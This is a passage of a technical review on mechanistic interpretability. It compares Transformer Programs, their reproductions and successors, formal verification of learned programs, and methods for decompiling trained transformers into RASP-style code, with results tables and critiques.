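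Standard transformers were more accurate than Transformer Programs in most tasks. Accuracy dropped for both when the maximum length and the number of symbols rose from 8 to 16, but it dropped more for Transformer Programs. In the hardest setting, the gap was more than 50 percentage points.

The results on real text were closer. In named entity recognition (marking names of people, places and organizations), the best Transformer Program had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer and 66.2 for always giving each word its most common label. On four text classification tasks, the two kinds of network were within three points. But on three of the four, a simple model that ignores word order came within about one point of the Transformer Program, so these tasks provide little evidence of how well the method composes operations.

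### Why training missed the short programs

Friedman and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is optimization rather than a lack of expressive power, since they can write a perfect Transformer Program for many of the tasks. To see where training goes wrong, they took the two-layer reversal program, set some parts of a network to the correct values by hand, and trained the rest on inputs of up to 16 tokens. The inner weights of the feed-forward layer and the final matrix always started at random values.

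| Other parts that started at random | Accuracy in three runs (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 23.2, 23.6, 24.1 |
| None | 99.9, 99.9, 80.8 |
| Input gates of the feed-forward layer | 95.1, 94.1, 95.3 |
| Predicate table of the first head | 99.1, 83.9, 78.2 |
| Gates of the first head | 35.5, 44.1, 41.8 |
| Predicate table of the second head | 37.9, 40.3, 18.5 |
| Gates of the second head | 17.1, 13.7, 20.2 |

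The network could learn the arithmetic in the feed-forward layer but usually could not learn where to attend. Friedman and colleagues slightly overstate this when they say that the network fails if even one attention component starts at random, because one run with a random predicate table in the first head still reached 99.1 percent.

The argument is convincing for reversal. A transformer can express the program and keeps it when training starts close enough to it, but gradient descent doesn't find it from a random start. Training also gives a weaker signal when the parts depend on each other. The second head is useful only once the first one supplies the length, and a correct length doesn't help until a later head uses it.

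### Reproductions and successors

*Learning Transformer Programs even better* (Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues, 2024) is a reproduction that added two tasks, addition with and without hint letters in front of the digits. *Reproduction Blog*, a second reproduction by Sochirca, Pocheva and colleagues, students at TU Delft, added a shift task and run-length encoding, which replaces repeated symbols with a count. The addition data later turned out to treat a whole answer as one token and allow only one digit in the second number, so earlier scores on that task are not comparable with newer ones.

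Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, made three changes:

- As the temperature falls, training gradually switches from softmax to sparsemax, a similar function that can give an option a weight of exactly zero.
- A categorical head combines its predicate table with a second kind of attention that scores positions on a continuous scale. A small network sets the proportions according to how far the table's attention pattern differs from a learned reference pattern.
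- The numbers that numerical heads add up carry position information, so the same value at two positions can count differently.

Accuracy rose from 76.44 to 80.80 percent on tokens by frequency and from 66.78 to 91.81 percent on double histogram. It changed little on tasks where it was already high. The programs also had fewer active rules, for example 894 instead of 1,334 for tokens by frequency. The new training schedule alone lowered accuracy on tokens by frequency to 73.61 percent.

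The large gain on double histogram depends on a weak baseline. Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.40 percent for the original method, which is higher than the improved method's score. Results on this task vary a lot with the random starting point, which could explain the discrepancy. A drawback of the blended attention is that a reader can't summarize the head by its predicate table alone.

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) aimed for shorter programs. In their Discrete Transformer, each variable is a single number. An attention head only copies a number from one position to another, and each feed-forward block computes one new number from two others. The researchers also use the switch from softmax to sparsemax.

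Zhang and colleagues also convert the model to code differently. They test each attention head for two patterns specified in advance. The head may always read from the same distance back, or it may always read the largest or smallest of the last few values. They record each feed-forward block's inputs and outputs and run symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. Finally, they substitute the formulas into each other, starting from the output, and simplify the result.

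One task was to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1. If $x$ is the current bit and $y$ the previous one, the feed-forward formula was

$$v = 3.57\,(x-0.41)(y-0.41)-0.61$$

and the output was $-0.56v+0.17x+0.17y$. None of these numbers means anything by itself, but multiplying out gives $0.99x+0.99y-2.00xy+0.01$. Up to rounding, this is $x+y-2xy$, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they are equal.

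The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number outputs. MIPS, an earlier system for recurrent networks, solved 21 of the 24. The Discrete Transformer also handled five tasks with fractions, which MIPS can't represent, such as calculating the height of a falling object. Its failures included bracket matching (98 percent accuracy) and a task about motion in a magnetic field (2 percent).

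These programs are much easier to read than the 2023 ones, though the tasks are also easier. The networks had at most two layers in the main experiments, and all sequences were ten tokens long. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rule their formula language can't express. For tasks like the parity of a whole string, the network could read its own earlier outputs, which served as a scratchpad.

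The conversion is also no longer exact. A Transformer Program's Python code follows from the network's weights, while a formula from symbolic regression is a good fit on the inputs tried. Heads also don't have to fit one of the two patterns, and some fitted neither. In the cases Zhang and colleagues traced, no later part of the network used the output of those heads.

The learned program depended on the architecture. To find the larger of the last two numbers, the network normally computed $y+\text{relu}(x-y)$ in a feed-forward block. When Zhang and colleagues removed all the feed-forward blocks, an attention head learned to read the larger number directly. So even if an extracted program correctly describes one network, it may only show which primitives that architecture made easy to implement.

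In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues learn a program in C-RASP, the counting dialect of RASP, directly from examples by local search, without training a network. They also use existing verification software to check C-RASP programs automatically.

### Whole answers instead of tokens

The learned programs are executable code over a small set of inputs, so researchers can check them much more thoroughly than an ordinary network. In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) checked programs for the original seven tasks and the two addition tasks. After correcting the addition data, they trained 2,160 networks, using 48 sizes for each task and five starting points for each size.

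Earlier work counted correct tokens. Lee and colleagues first added a stricter score, which counts an answer as correct only if every scored token is right. For each task, the table shows the best network, the best result after they tried changes to the training, and whether they found an input on which the program fails.

| Task | Tokens correct (%) | Whole answers correct (%) | Whole answers after changes (%) | Failing input found |
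|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | No, after changes |
| Sorting | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | No, after changes |
| Reversal | 99.96 | 99.79 | 99.79 | Yes |
| Dyck-1 | 99.89 | 98.60 | 98.60 | Yes |
| Dyck-2 | 99.35 | 95.75 | 96.50 | Yes |
| Double histogram | 98.41 | 97.45 | 100.00 | No, after changes |
| Tokens by frequency | 82.89 | 16.45 | 57.60 | Yes |
| Addition | 75.12 | 2.73 | 76.30 | Yes |
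| Addition with hints | 91.52 | 39.66 | 84.22 | Yes |

The best addition network got 75.12 percent of the tokens right but only 2.73 percent of the sums. Token accuracy is higher partly because the scoring includes filler after the end of the answer, which a network can get right without doing any arithmetic. The scoring for the tokens-by-frequency task also includes this filler.

Changes to the training data improved accuracy the most. The two numbers being added had one or two digits each. Training on more examples overall, and on more pairs of two-digit numbers, raised addition accuracy from 2.73 to 58.48 percent. Larger networks and different training times raised it to 76.30 percent. The final program still computes 19 + 22 as 31, dropping the carry.

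The hints were also less useful than those of Zhou and colleagues, because the letters restart at the left of each number. In 9 + 99, for example, the letter "a" marks the units digit of the first number and the tens digit of the second.

Improvements on tokens by frequency are harder to attribute to any one change because the new data contained more ties, the network was larger, there were more examples, and the test inputs had changed. The changes by Lai-Dang and colleagues didn't help when Lee and colleagues implemented them for this task. Average token accuracy was 64.98 percent with the changes and 81.78 percent without them. Lee and colleagues' version may differ from the original, and they didn't isolate the effect of each change.

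### Accuracy lost in the conversion

A network in training uses blends of variables, so its accuracy at that stage is a poor guide to how well the converted program will work. One addition network answered 90.50 percent of problems fully correctly after 71 passes over the data. Lee and colleagues extracted a program from the same checkpoint, and it got 14.16 percent right. They scored the program only on the digits of the answer, which if anything raised its score.

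For example, if a gate gives a weight of 0.6 to the tokens and 0.4 to a carry, later parts of the network can learn to use the mixture. The conversion then keeps the tokens and discards the carry.

Lowering the temperature slowly is supposed to give the network time to adapt, but it doesn't always work. After 500 passes, the same addition network's accuracy had dropped from its peak of 90.50 percent to 56.12 percent. Five double histogram networks all exceeded 99.89 percent accuracy while their choices were still soft, but their final programs scored 32.01, 92.10, 77.28, 96.90 and 100.00 percent.

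These figures support Friedman and colleagues' view that optimization is a serious problem. They also show that some of the problem arises in the last part of training, since gradient descent had found a good solution that no single choice of variables could reproduce.

For tokens by frequency, it is less clear that optimization is the only problem. Lee and colleagues wrote a correct two-layer program for this task, but it uses one very large lookup table, with on the order of $8^6$ (about 260,000) entries for eight positions and six symbols. The lookup tables in the trained networks each read only two variables. It is therefore an open question whether a correct program exists at the size they trained.

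### Seven copies of 4

A program can get a perfect score on a random test set and still be wrong. To look for errors, Lee and colleagues translated the programs into logical constraints and used Z3, an automatic theorem prover, to search for an input that gives a wrong answer. They ran the Python program on any input Z3 found to confirm the error. When there were few enough possible inputs, they tried them all.

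The best histogram program got every test answer right, but Z3 found that it fails on an input of seven 4s. It outputs 6 at every position instead of 7.

The code shows why. A numerical head selects all positions with a 4 and correctly counts seven, but the final matrix has columns only for the answers 1 to 6. The columns come from the answers in the training data, which never included 7. Seven symbols drawn at random from a set of six have a 1 in 46,656 chance of all being the same, so neither the training set nor the test set was likely to contain such an input.

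Lee and colleagues then checked a second histogram network of the same size on all 335,922 inputs of up to seven numbers. It failed on 42: six in which one number occurred seven times, and 36 in which one number occurred six times. The missing column can't explain those 36, because 6 was an available answer. Large counts were rare in training, and the network had evidently not learned to handle them well.

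They retrained the network from five starting points, with extra examples that had large counts. All five were correct on all 335,922 allowed inputs. Because the check was exhaustive, it proves that the networks are correct on that set, but not on longer inputs.

The same remedy failed for sorting. The original program turned six 3s into 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3. Training on extra examples with many equal numbers fixed such inputs but caused other errors, raising the average number of failures from 11 to about 48 of 19,530 inputs. After about 30 training runs with various mixtures of examples, one network sorted every input correctly.

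Checking also takes much longer as inputs get longer. For the double histogram program, Z3 took about 100 minutes for inputs of seven tokens, including the start token. It didn't finish within eight hours for eight tokens, so Lee and colleagues ran the program on all 279,936 inputs of that length.

### A correct count and a wrong answer

Unlike the missing column, most errors don't have a simple cause that a reader can find in the code. Lee and colleagues traced a mistake in a program that lists the distinct numbers in the input from most to least frequent. For 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should output 4, 3, 1, but it outputs 4, 4, 1.

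One of the program's heads counts the 4s in the input when it is at the first or second position. It finds four, which is correct. The final matrix multiplies this count by a weight for each possible answer and adds the result to the scores from the rest of the program. At the second position, the two leading candidates have these scores:

| Contribution | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else | 15.894 | 15.797 |
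| Count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Without the count, the correct answer, 3, would narrowly have the highest score. The count lowers the score of 3 much more than that of 4, so the program outputs a second 4. Every operation in this trace works as coded. The mistake is in the weights, which make a correct count favor the wrong answer.

After retraining, the program gave 4, 1, 1 for the same input. This time a head correctly counted two 3s, and that count lowered the score of 3 and raised the score of 1.

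The trace only partly explains the error. The count also feeds later operations, whose effects are included in "everything else", so the table doesn't show what the program would do without the head. The weight on this count presumably helps on other inputs. We can't tell whether the weight is bad without knowing what the other terms are for, and the program has 96 heads and feed-forward blocks in 2,145 lines.

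### Readable code and understood algorithms

Each line of a Transformer Program is easy to understand, because a reader can tell what every head selects, which variables it reads and how its output affects the scores. Friedman and colleagues count this as interpretability but acknowledge that the programs can be complicated and unintuitive. For harder tasks, they suggest seeing a program as a collection of individually readable features rather than a single algorithm.

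Whether the code is an explanation depends on the question. It fully explains why the histogram program printed 6 for seven 4s. We can also check code by running it on every input or using a theorem prover, but neither requires understanding the program. The double histogram program passed every check on inputs of up to seven numbers, but that doesn't show what method it uses.

The repaired histogram program works differently from a handwritten one, which counts the matching tokens and outputs the count. In the retrained network, Lee and colleagues found a head that counts the seven 4s in an input, and a later head that adds up these counts over the seven positions to get 49.

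| Contribution | Answer 6 | Answer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything else | −57.205 | −117.785 |
| Count (7) | 8.769 | −7.019 |
| Sum of counts (49) | 102.845 | 192.605 |
| Total | 54.409 | 67.800 |

The count of 7 by itself raises the score of 6 and lowers the score of 7, but the sum of the counts outweighs this, so the program gives the right answer. Everything in the table is exact, and the network is correct on all 335,922 inputs, but it would be wrong to say that it counts the matching tokens and outputs the count. Deleting only the second head, which might look redundant, would make the program answer 6 on this input.

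A description of an algorithm should let us predict what the program does on new inputs, or after such a change, without running it. The two-line reversal program does this, since a reader can see that it works for any word. With a sum of hundreds of small rules, a reader has to do the addition, which amounts to running the program by hand. Shorter code helps only if it removes this need. Lai-Dang and colleagues cut the frequency program from 1,334 rules to 894, which is still far too many for a reader to predict its output, whereas the Discrete Transformer's $x+y-2xy$ is short enough to check by eye.

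Some tasks, such as recognizing names in news articles, may have no short algorithm, in which case a long list of rules is the best possible explanation. Sorting and reversal do have short programs, and the learned code for them is long because training produced a different solution.

Sums of special cases are also tied to the lengths in the training data. A Transformer Program is undefined on inputs beyond its maximum length, because its position variable has only $k$ values, so nobody can test whether it generalizes to longer inputs. Ordinary transformers can be tested this way, and Huang and colleagues report that the ones that generalize are often those that can be turned into short programs.

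## Extracting a program from an ordinary transformer

Friedman and colleagues can convert their networks to code because they restricted the networks before training. An ordinary transformer has no such restrictions, so researchers have to derive a program from its trained weights, a process called decompilation. Some researchers train a second network to translate weights into code, while Huang and colleagues rewrite the transformer's arithmetic as a program and then simplify it.

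### Decompilers that learn from compiled models

Training a network to translate weights into code requires many pairs of weights and code, and Tracr can generate as many as needed. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) wrote a generator that starts with `tokens` and `indices`, applies randomly chosen RASP functions to the variables already available, and stops when everything has fed into a single output. They compiled the programs, discarded those that Tracr couldn't handle, and kept about 533,000 pairs, with programs of 5 to 12 lines. Their decompiler, adapted from OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper, receives each weight matrix as one long list of numbers, labelled with its layer and head, and writes the program piece by piece.

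They tested the decompiler on 1,000 new programs, both with the correct beginning of the program supplied at every step and with the decompiler continuing from its own output.

| Share of test programs (%) | Correct beginning supplied | Continuing from its own output |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original | 30 | 26 |
| Compiles | 60 | 91 |
| Same outputs as the original | 41 | 73 |

The paper's headline figures, over 30 percent exact and over 70 percent functionally equivalent, therefore come from different settings. In the realistic setting, without help, about a quarter of the programs are exact. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest that more programs run in this setting because the decompiler has access to its own earlier choices and can stay consistent with them.

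Two different programs can be equivalent. In one example, the first program took the absolute value of a number and the second replaced negative numbers with zero. The results were the same because the number came from `selector_width`, which is never negative.

Baker worked on the same translation from weights to code in a Cambridge master's thesis, *Inverse Tracr* (2023). Langosco, Baker and colleagues also worked on it in *Towards Meta-Models for Automated Interpretability* (2024).

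There is good reason to doubt that such decompilers would work on trained networks. Thurnherr and Riesen point out that compiled weights are very sparse, while trained weights are dense. The decompiler also learns, in effect, to reverse Tracr's compilation rules, which gradient descent doesn't follow. Retraining it on ordinary networks would require matching programs, which nobody has. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest training on compressed Tracr models instead, but when Lindner and colleagues compressed a sorting model, it no longer stored the target position as its program specified, so some training labels could be wrong.

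A learned decompiler also produces RASP code whether or not the network runs anything like it. Researchers could compare the code's outputs with the network's, but that wouldn't catch a program that produces the same outputs by a different method. *Why I'm excited about meta-models for interpretability* raises a similar worry about models that interpret another network's internal values. When we don't know the right answer, we can't easily tell a real interpretation from a plausible but superficial one.

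Thurnherr and Riesen's best decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it can decompile, which makes size a practical obstacle.

### One head as four selectors

Huang and colleagues' method needs no training examples, because the program starts as an exact copy of the network's calculation. To their knowledge, it is the first method that converts normally trained transformers to RASP.

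Consider a transformer with one layer and one head. Let $t_i$ be the one-hot code of the token at position $i$, and $p_i$ the one-hot code of the position itself. The network turns these into the vector $x_i = Et_i + Pp_i$, where $E$ and $P$ are its token and position embeddings. The head's score for reading position $j$ from position $i$ is the product of a query $Qx_i$ and a key $Kx_j$. Since each vector is a sum of two parts, the product has four:

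$$x_i^{\top}Q^{\top}Kx_j = t_i^{\top}A_{1}\,t_j + t_i^{\top}A_{2}\,p_j + p_i^{\top}A_{3}\,t_j + p_i^{\top}A_{4}\,p_j$$

Here $A_1 = E^{\top}Q^{\top}KE$, and the other three matrices replace one or both $E$'s with $P$. Each term is a selector in D-RASP. The rows and columns of $A_1$ correspond to tokens, so the entry in row "h" and column "l" is the amount the head adds to the score when an "h" attends to an "l". If the alphabet has 26 letters, $A_1$ is 26 by 26, whether the network's vectors have 16 dimensions or 256.

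The complete program, with the five final projections on one line, is:

```
s1 = select(q=token, k=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=pos)
s3 = select(q=pos,   k=token)
s4 = select(q=pos,   k=pos)
a1 = aggregate(s1+s2+s3+s4, token)
a2 = aggregate(s1+s2+s3+s4, pos)
m  = elementwise(token, pos, a1, a2)
prediction = softmax(project(token) + project(pos)
                     + project(a1) + project(a2) + project(m))
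```

The head adds the four scores, applies softmax and takes a weighted average. The variable `a1` holds the share of attention on each token, and `a2` the share on each position. The feed-forward layer computes `m` from all four variables. Each `project` multiplies a variable by a matrix to score every possible next token, and the network adds these scores. The program has 13 lines when written with one operation per line.

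### Layer normalization

Multiplying out the score works only if the head reads the sum $Et_i + Pp_i$ as it is. Layer normalization gets in the way. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, and this divisor changes with the input, so the parts of the sum no longer contribute separately. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can stand in for the divisor:

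$$\frac{x-\bar x}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma+\beta \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; (x-\bar x)\,\gamma'+\beta$$

They call this the linear layer norm assumption, and their proof that the translation is exact depends on it. In practice, they train the constants $\gamma'$ to keep the outputs close to the original and then check how close they are. They cite Baroni and colleagues (2025), who found that fine-tuned language models can satisfy the assumption with little loss of performance. The assumption still has to be tested on the small networks in these experiments, and most of the failures occur because it does not hold.

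### One variable for every path

In a deeper network, a second-layer head reads everything the first layer wrote. D-RASP keeps each contribution in its own variable, so it has one variable for every path that information can take from the input through the heads.

In a network with four heads per layer, the number of variables grows tenfold with each layer. Each head produces a new averaged version of every existing variable, which multiplies the number by five. Huang and colleagues also try to split the feed-forward layer into separate functions of one variable each, which doubles the number of variables. Starting with `token` and `pos`, the network has 20 variables after one layer, 200 after two, 2,000 after three and 20,000 after four.

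The rewriting of a four-layer, four-head network that finds the most frequent letter in a string has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a one-layer network trained on the same task. Nearly all of the lines are selectors for the fourth layer. Each head in that layer needs one selector for every pair of the 2,000 variables, plus one for each variable that can attract attention regardless of the query, which makes 4,002,000 selectors per head.

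### Pruning by intervention

Huang and colleagues avoid writing out the 16 million lines by pruning in stages. They first remove connections between whole heads and feed-forward layers, then split what is left into paths and prune again, and finally prune the individual selectors.

At each stage, every connection has a gate, and gradient descent adjusts all the gates together. It minimizes the difference between the pruned and original networks' outputs, plus a penalty for each connection kept. Cutting a connection replaces its value with a learned constant vector that is the same at every position. This removes information about the input but, unlike replacing the value with zeros, can keep the part of the component's output that is the same for every input.

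A larger penalty gives a shorter program that agrees less well with the network. Huang and colleagues repeat the pruning with many penalties and measure each program's match accuracy. This is the share of inputs on which the program gives the same answer as the network at every scored position. They count the extraction as a success if any program reaches 90 percent, and choose the shortest one that does.

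### Matching the library

The pruned program still contains matrices and functions taken from the network. Huang and colleagues try to replace each of these with an entry from their library, whose matrices include:

- the identity, which makes a position read from positions holding the same value;
- a shifted identity, for example to read from the previous position;
- a matrix that selects every second or third position;
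- matrices that favour early or late entries, or one special token;
- all zeros, which gives uniform attention.

The library for elementwise operations is also short. One entry returns its input unchanged, another keeps only the largest value in a vector, and a third combines several variables into one. The program uses a replacement if the match accuracy stays close enough to its previous value. For matrices, the match accuracy must stay above 95 percent of its value after pruning.

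When no known matrix fits a learned one, Huang and colleagues use gradient descent to push its entries towards zero or other whole numbers, which makes it easier to read. When no known function fits, they feed sample inputs to the learned function and look at which tokens it promotes.

### Which networks gave programs

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers with one, two or four layers on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages. In the language tasks, the network reads a valid string and must output every symbol that could come next. Training inputs had up to 50 tokens, and a network counted as generalizing to longer inputs if it got at least 90 percent of inputs of 101 to 150 tokens right. The researchers searched over many settings and, for each task, kept the network that generalized best, along with some others for comparison. They then tried to extract programs that match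 the networks at all lengths up to 150.

| | Tasks where some network generalized | Program extracted | Tasks where none generalized | Program extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

No network generalized on three of the algorithmic tasks (parity, addition and copying strings with repeated tokens). On the other eight tasks, extraction produced a program from every selected network that generalized and from none that didn't. We would expect this from the length-generalization conjecture if networks generalize because they run short programs.

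The result depended on more than the architecture. Two networks that count from one number to another both had one layer and four heads and differed only in their learning rate. A program could be extracted from the network that got 94.8 percent of the longest inputs right, but not from the other, which got none right.

Some of the failures are uninformative because the network hadn't learned the task. The addition network was right on only 50 percent of inputs at the training lengths, and one formal-language network on 68 percent. The network for another language missed the cut-off for generalizing by less than two points. Some of the successes were also on easy tasks. Three of the nine languages need no attention, because the next symbol depends only on the current one or the answer is always the same. For example, the program for $(10)^*$, the string "10" repeated any number of times,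 is a single table of which symbol may follow which. These cases show that the method finds short programs, but they are weak evidence about composition.

### Three extracted programs

**Most frequent letter.** Pruning reduced both networks for this task, the one with 56 lines and the one with 16,201,616, to the same three lines:

```
a1         = aggregate(no selector, token)
logits     = project(a1, identity)
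prediction = softmax(logits)
```

With no selector, the head reads evenly from all positions. For "obro" with a start token and a separator, `a1` is 1/3 for "o" and 1/6 for each other token in the input. The matrix in the second line gives each ordinary letter a score proportional to its share and ignores the special tokens, so the prediction is "o". Everything in this program comes from the library.

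**Sorting.** The network writes the sorted list one number at a time. After the input 10, 15, 4, 9, it has to write 4, 9, 10, 15 and an end token:

```
s1         = select(q=token, k=token, learned matrix)
a1         = aggregate(s1, token)
new_a1     = elementwise(a1, learned function)
logits     = project(new_a1, identity)
prediction = softmax(logits)
```

When the current number is 9, the head attends more to 10 than to 15, and the elementwise function keeps only the 10. When the current number is 15, no larger number exists, so the head spreads its attention widely and the function promotes the end token.

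No library entry could replace the selector or the function, but the whole procedure is close to the one-line sort that Zhou and colleagues had written in advance. The program for copying strings without repeated tokens, by contrast, is the induction program, and it consists entirely of library entries.

**Brackets nested at most four deep.** With one kind of bracket, a network only has to track the depth. The program is shorter than the handwritten RASP programs for brackets:

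```
a1         = aggregate(no selector, token)
new_a1     = elementwise(a1, learned function)
logits     = project(new_a1, identity)
prediction = sigmoid(logits)
```

The sigmoid is applied separately to each symbol to determine whether it may come next. The variable `a1` holds the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start token. The start token occurs exactly once, so dividing the bracket shares by its share gives the bracket counts. After "(()", the shares are 1/2 for opening brackets, 1/4 for closing brackets and 1/4 for the start token. The difference between the bracket shares is 1/4, the same as the start token's share, so the depth is 1. After "((((", the difference is 4/5 and the start token's share is 1/5, so the depth is 4.

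The learned function, where nearly all the computation happens, allows another opening bracket if the depth is below 4, a closing bracket if it is above 0, and the end of the string if it is 0. Huang and colleagues worked this out from sample inputs because no library entry matches the function.

The identity matrix in the last step of the sorting and bracket programs comes from the extraction method and shouldn't count as a primitive found in the network. When a function matches no primitive, the method merges the network's final matrices into it, so that the function outputs a score for each token, and puts an identity matrix in their place.

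### Programs compared with circuits

Huang and colleagues build their pruning on circuit discovery, but they argue that a program explains more than a circuit because it shows what operation each component performs, as well as which components matter and how they connect. In the copying network, a circuit drawn over positions would connect the prediction to every place in the input where the relevant pair of tokens could be. The program replaces all these connections with one line that finds the token after the earlier match.

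Their experiment with random seeds supports this argument. They trained ten networks on each task with the same architecture and settings but different random starting points:

| Task | Generalized | Gave a program | Different pruned circuits | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Majority of 0s and 1s | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
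| Count between two numbers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sort | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copy, no repeated pair of neighbours | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Copy, no repeated token | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Reverse, no repeated token | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The ten networks for the most frequent letter have seven different circuits but run the same program. The program doesn't depend on which head does the averaging, so comparing only the circuits would have suggested seven mechanisms.

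The contrast between programs and circuits is weaker for input length. Huang and colleagues say that circuits are specific to one length, but the graph from their first pruning stage is an ordinary circuit between components, and they test it on inputs of all lengths up to 150. When a circuit is specific to one length, the reason is usually the inputs researchers used to find it. The main advantage of programs is that they name the operations.

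The extracted program can also change while the network's accuracy stays about the same. One network learned to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats. After 3,300 training steps, it was nearly perfect at all lengths, and its program found the right place by adding the scores of two selectors, much as Tracr handles "and". By the end of training, its accuracy was about the same, but its program combined each token with the previous two into one large variable and matched on that. The later program was more complicated and agreed less well with the network (91 percent instead of 99).

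The extracted program can also depend on the architecture. For the interleaved majorities, a network with four layers and one head gave a seven-line program, while one with two layers and two heads gave a program of at least 19 lines, some of which cancel each other out.

### When extraction fails

When decompilation fails on a network that doesn't generalize, Huang and colleagues regard this "not as a failure of the method, but as an interesting scientific insight". They reason that such a network probably uses heuristics, so it has no short program to extract.

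A critic could object that, with this reasoning, no result could count against the method, because a successful extraction would confirm that the network runs a short program and a failed one would be attributed to the network.

Huang and colleagues reply that they never claimed the method works on every network. Their expectation about which networks should fail also comes from earlier work on length generalization. This is a reasonable defence because researchers can measure length generalization without decompiling anything, so the results could have contradicted the prediction. In the main experiment on algorithmic tasks, the results were consistent with it.

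In the seed experiment, at least six of the 80 networks broke the pattern that networks yield programs when they generalize and not otherwise. Two of the ten networks for the interleaved majorities yielded programs although none of the ten generalized, and at least one network for reversal also yielded one without generalizing. At least three networks that copied strings without repeated pairs generalized but yielded no program. The association is still strong, but we can't infer from a failed extraction alone that a particular network lacks a short program.

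Another experiment weakens the inference. The method requires a program to reproduce the network's answers, including its mistakes, on inputs up to length 150. Extraction would therefore fail for a network that ran a short program on familiar lengths but gave erratic answers on longer ones. To test this, Huang and colleagues took six networks that were at least 99.4 percent accurate on training lengths but poor on the longest inputs, and required agreement only up to length 50. Three then became decompilable. The other three still failed, with almost no agreement after the method replaced layer normalization. So some networks that don't generalize seem to have a compact description on the inputs they handle well, though that description wouldn't explain why they fail on longer ones.

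The networks for five formal languages pose the most serious problem for the argument. They generalized, with correct answers on every test input up to length 150, but no program could be extracted from them. In each case, the linear layer norm assumption failed.

| Language | A short way to solve it |
|---|---|
| Brackets nested at most three deep | The program for depth 4, with 3 as the limit |
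| Strings of 0s and 1s without "000" | Check the current and previous symbols |
| $(aaaa)^*$ | Check whether the distance from the start is a multiple of 4 |
| $(abab)^*$ | The same check, plus the current symbol |
| Strings of 0s, 1s and 2s whose last symbol other than 2 is 0 | None in C-RASP |

The last language supports Huang and colleagues' view. According to theory, C-RASP can't express it, so we would expect to find no short program. They suggest the network did well only because they hadn't designed especially hard test strings.

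The other four languages all have short D-RASP programs. The extracted program for $(aa)^*$ finds the index of the start token and checks whether the distance from it is even, and $(aaaa)^*$ needs only a different check. This shows only that short programs exist. The networks may have used layer normalization as part of a different method, or they may run the short program in a form that breaks when a constant replaces the divisor, and the failures don't show which.

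Huang and colleagues admit that extraction can fail on a network that runs a short program, either because the assumption about layer normalization fails or because a feed-forward layer can't be split. They call this uncommon, since the assumption usually holds for networks that generalize. But it failed for five of the 14 languages in which a network generalized. They also argue that the assumption doesn't limit the method, because it fails only where there is no short program. For four of these languages, that conclusion rests on the failed extraction.

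Most of the networks that had failed still needed many connections to reach 90 percent agreement when the original layer normalization stayed in place. This is some evidence that their mechanisms really are more tangled, though a dense circuit could also come from several heads jointly performing one simple step.

A better test would use networks that contain a known short program but have realistic weights, such as the ones Gupta and colleagues trained. A failure on an ordinary network would be good evidence that the network does something else if the method nearly always recovered the known programs, but little evidence if it often missed them.

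### What 90 percent agreement leaves open

The 90 percent threshold is demanding for a network that writes long answers, because a single wrong token makes the whole answer a mismatch. If errors were independent, a program that matched 90 percent of 100-token answers would be right on about 99.9 percent of tokens. The threshold is much weaker for tasks with a single yes-or-no answer, since guessing would match about half the time.

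The threshold also doesn't account for where the mismatches occur. Test lengths are spread roughly evenly up to 150, so a program that agreed on every input up to length 135 and on none beyond that would still pass. Random test inputs rarely include unusual cases, such as the seven 4s that exposed the error in the histogram program.

Huang and colleagues apply the threshold before they substitute library entries, so two of the published programs end up below it. The substitutions lowered match accuracy from 92 to 80 percent for one of the interleaved-majority programs, from 94 to 86 percent for a counting program, and from 95 to 90 percent for the sorting program. On average, however, the decompilable networks had a match accuracy of 93 percent after the first round of pruning and 95 percent at the end, so the simplifications usually did not reduce it.

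Choosing the shortest program above 90 percent also favours programs that leave something out. The pruning shows that the remaining parts can reproduce most answers when constants replace the rest, but the original network may still use the parts that were removed. For example, the program could omit backup heads.

The choice of program is fairly stable across pruning runs. Huang and colleagues compared all runs above 90 percent for 21 networks. For 10 networks, every run gave the same program, and for 17, every run gave a circuit that contained the published one or was part of it.

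### A short program or a program of known primitives

The library's entries replaced only 34 percent of the selectors, 30 percent of the projections and 19 percent of the feed-forward operations in the published programs. So although there is good evidence that many of these small networks run short programs, there is much less evidence that those programs consist of primitives named in advance.

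A learned matrix can fail to match a library entry for a trivial reason. In the program for reversing strings without repeated tokens, several matrices look much like library entries, but only one passed the replacement test. Huang and colleagues think the others failed because special tokens such as the separator need treatment the library doesn't provide. They also suggest that researchers can inspect an unexplained function and add it to the library as a new entry. That would raise the share of matched steps, but the new entry would count as a primitive named in advance only in tests of later networks.

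The number of lines can also be misleading. The copying program that combines three tokens into one variable has 16 ordinary symbols, so that variable has at least 4,096 possible values. Its selector is one line of code but represents a matrix with more than 16 million entries. The selector is still easy to understand because the entries follow a simple rule, which is to match if two particular tokens agree. If they followed no rule, the program would have the same number of lines but explain almost nothing.

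Friedman and colleagues chose the operations in Transformer Programs before training, but the code can run to hundreds of lines. By contrast, the extracted bracket program has four lines, and its main step is a function that nobody had named until Huang and colleagues looked inside the network.

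## Applying the test to language models

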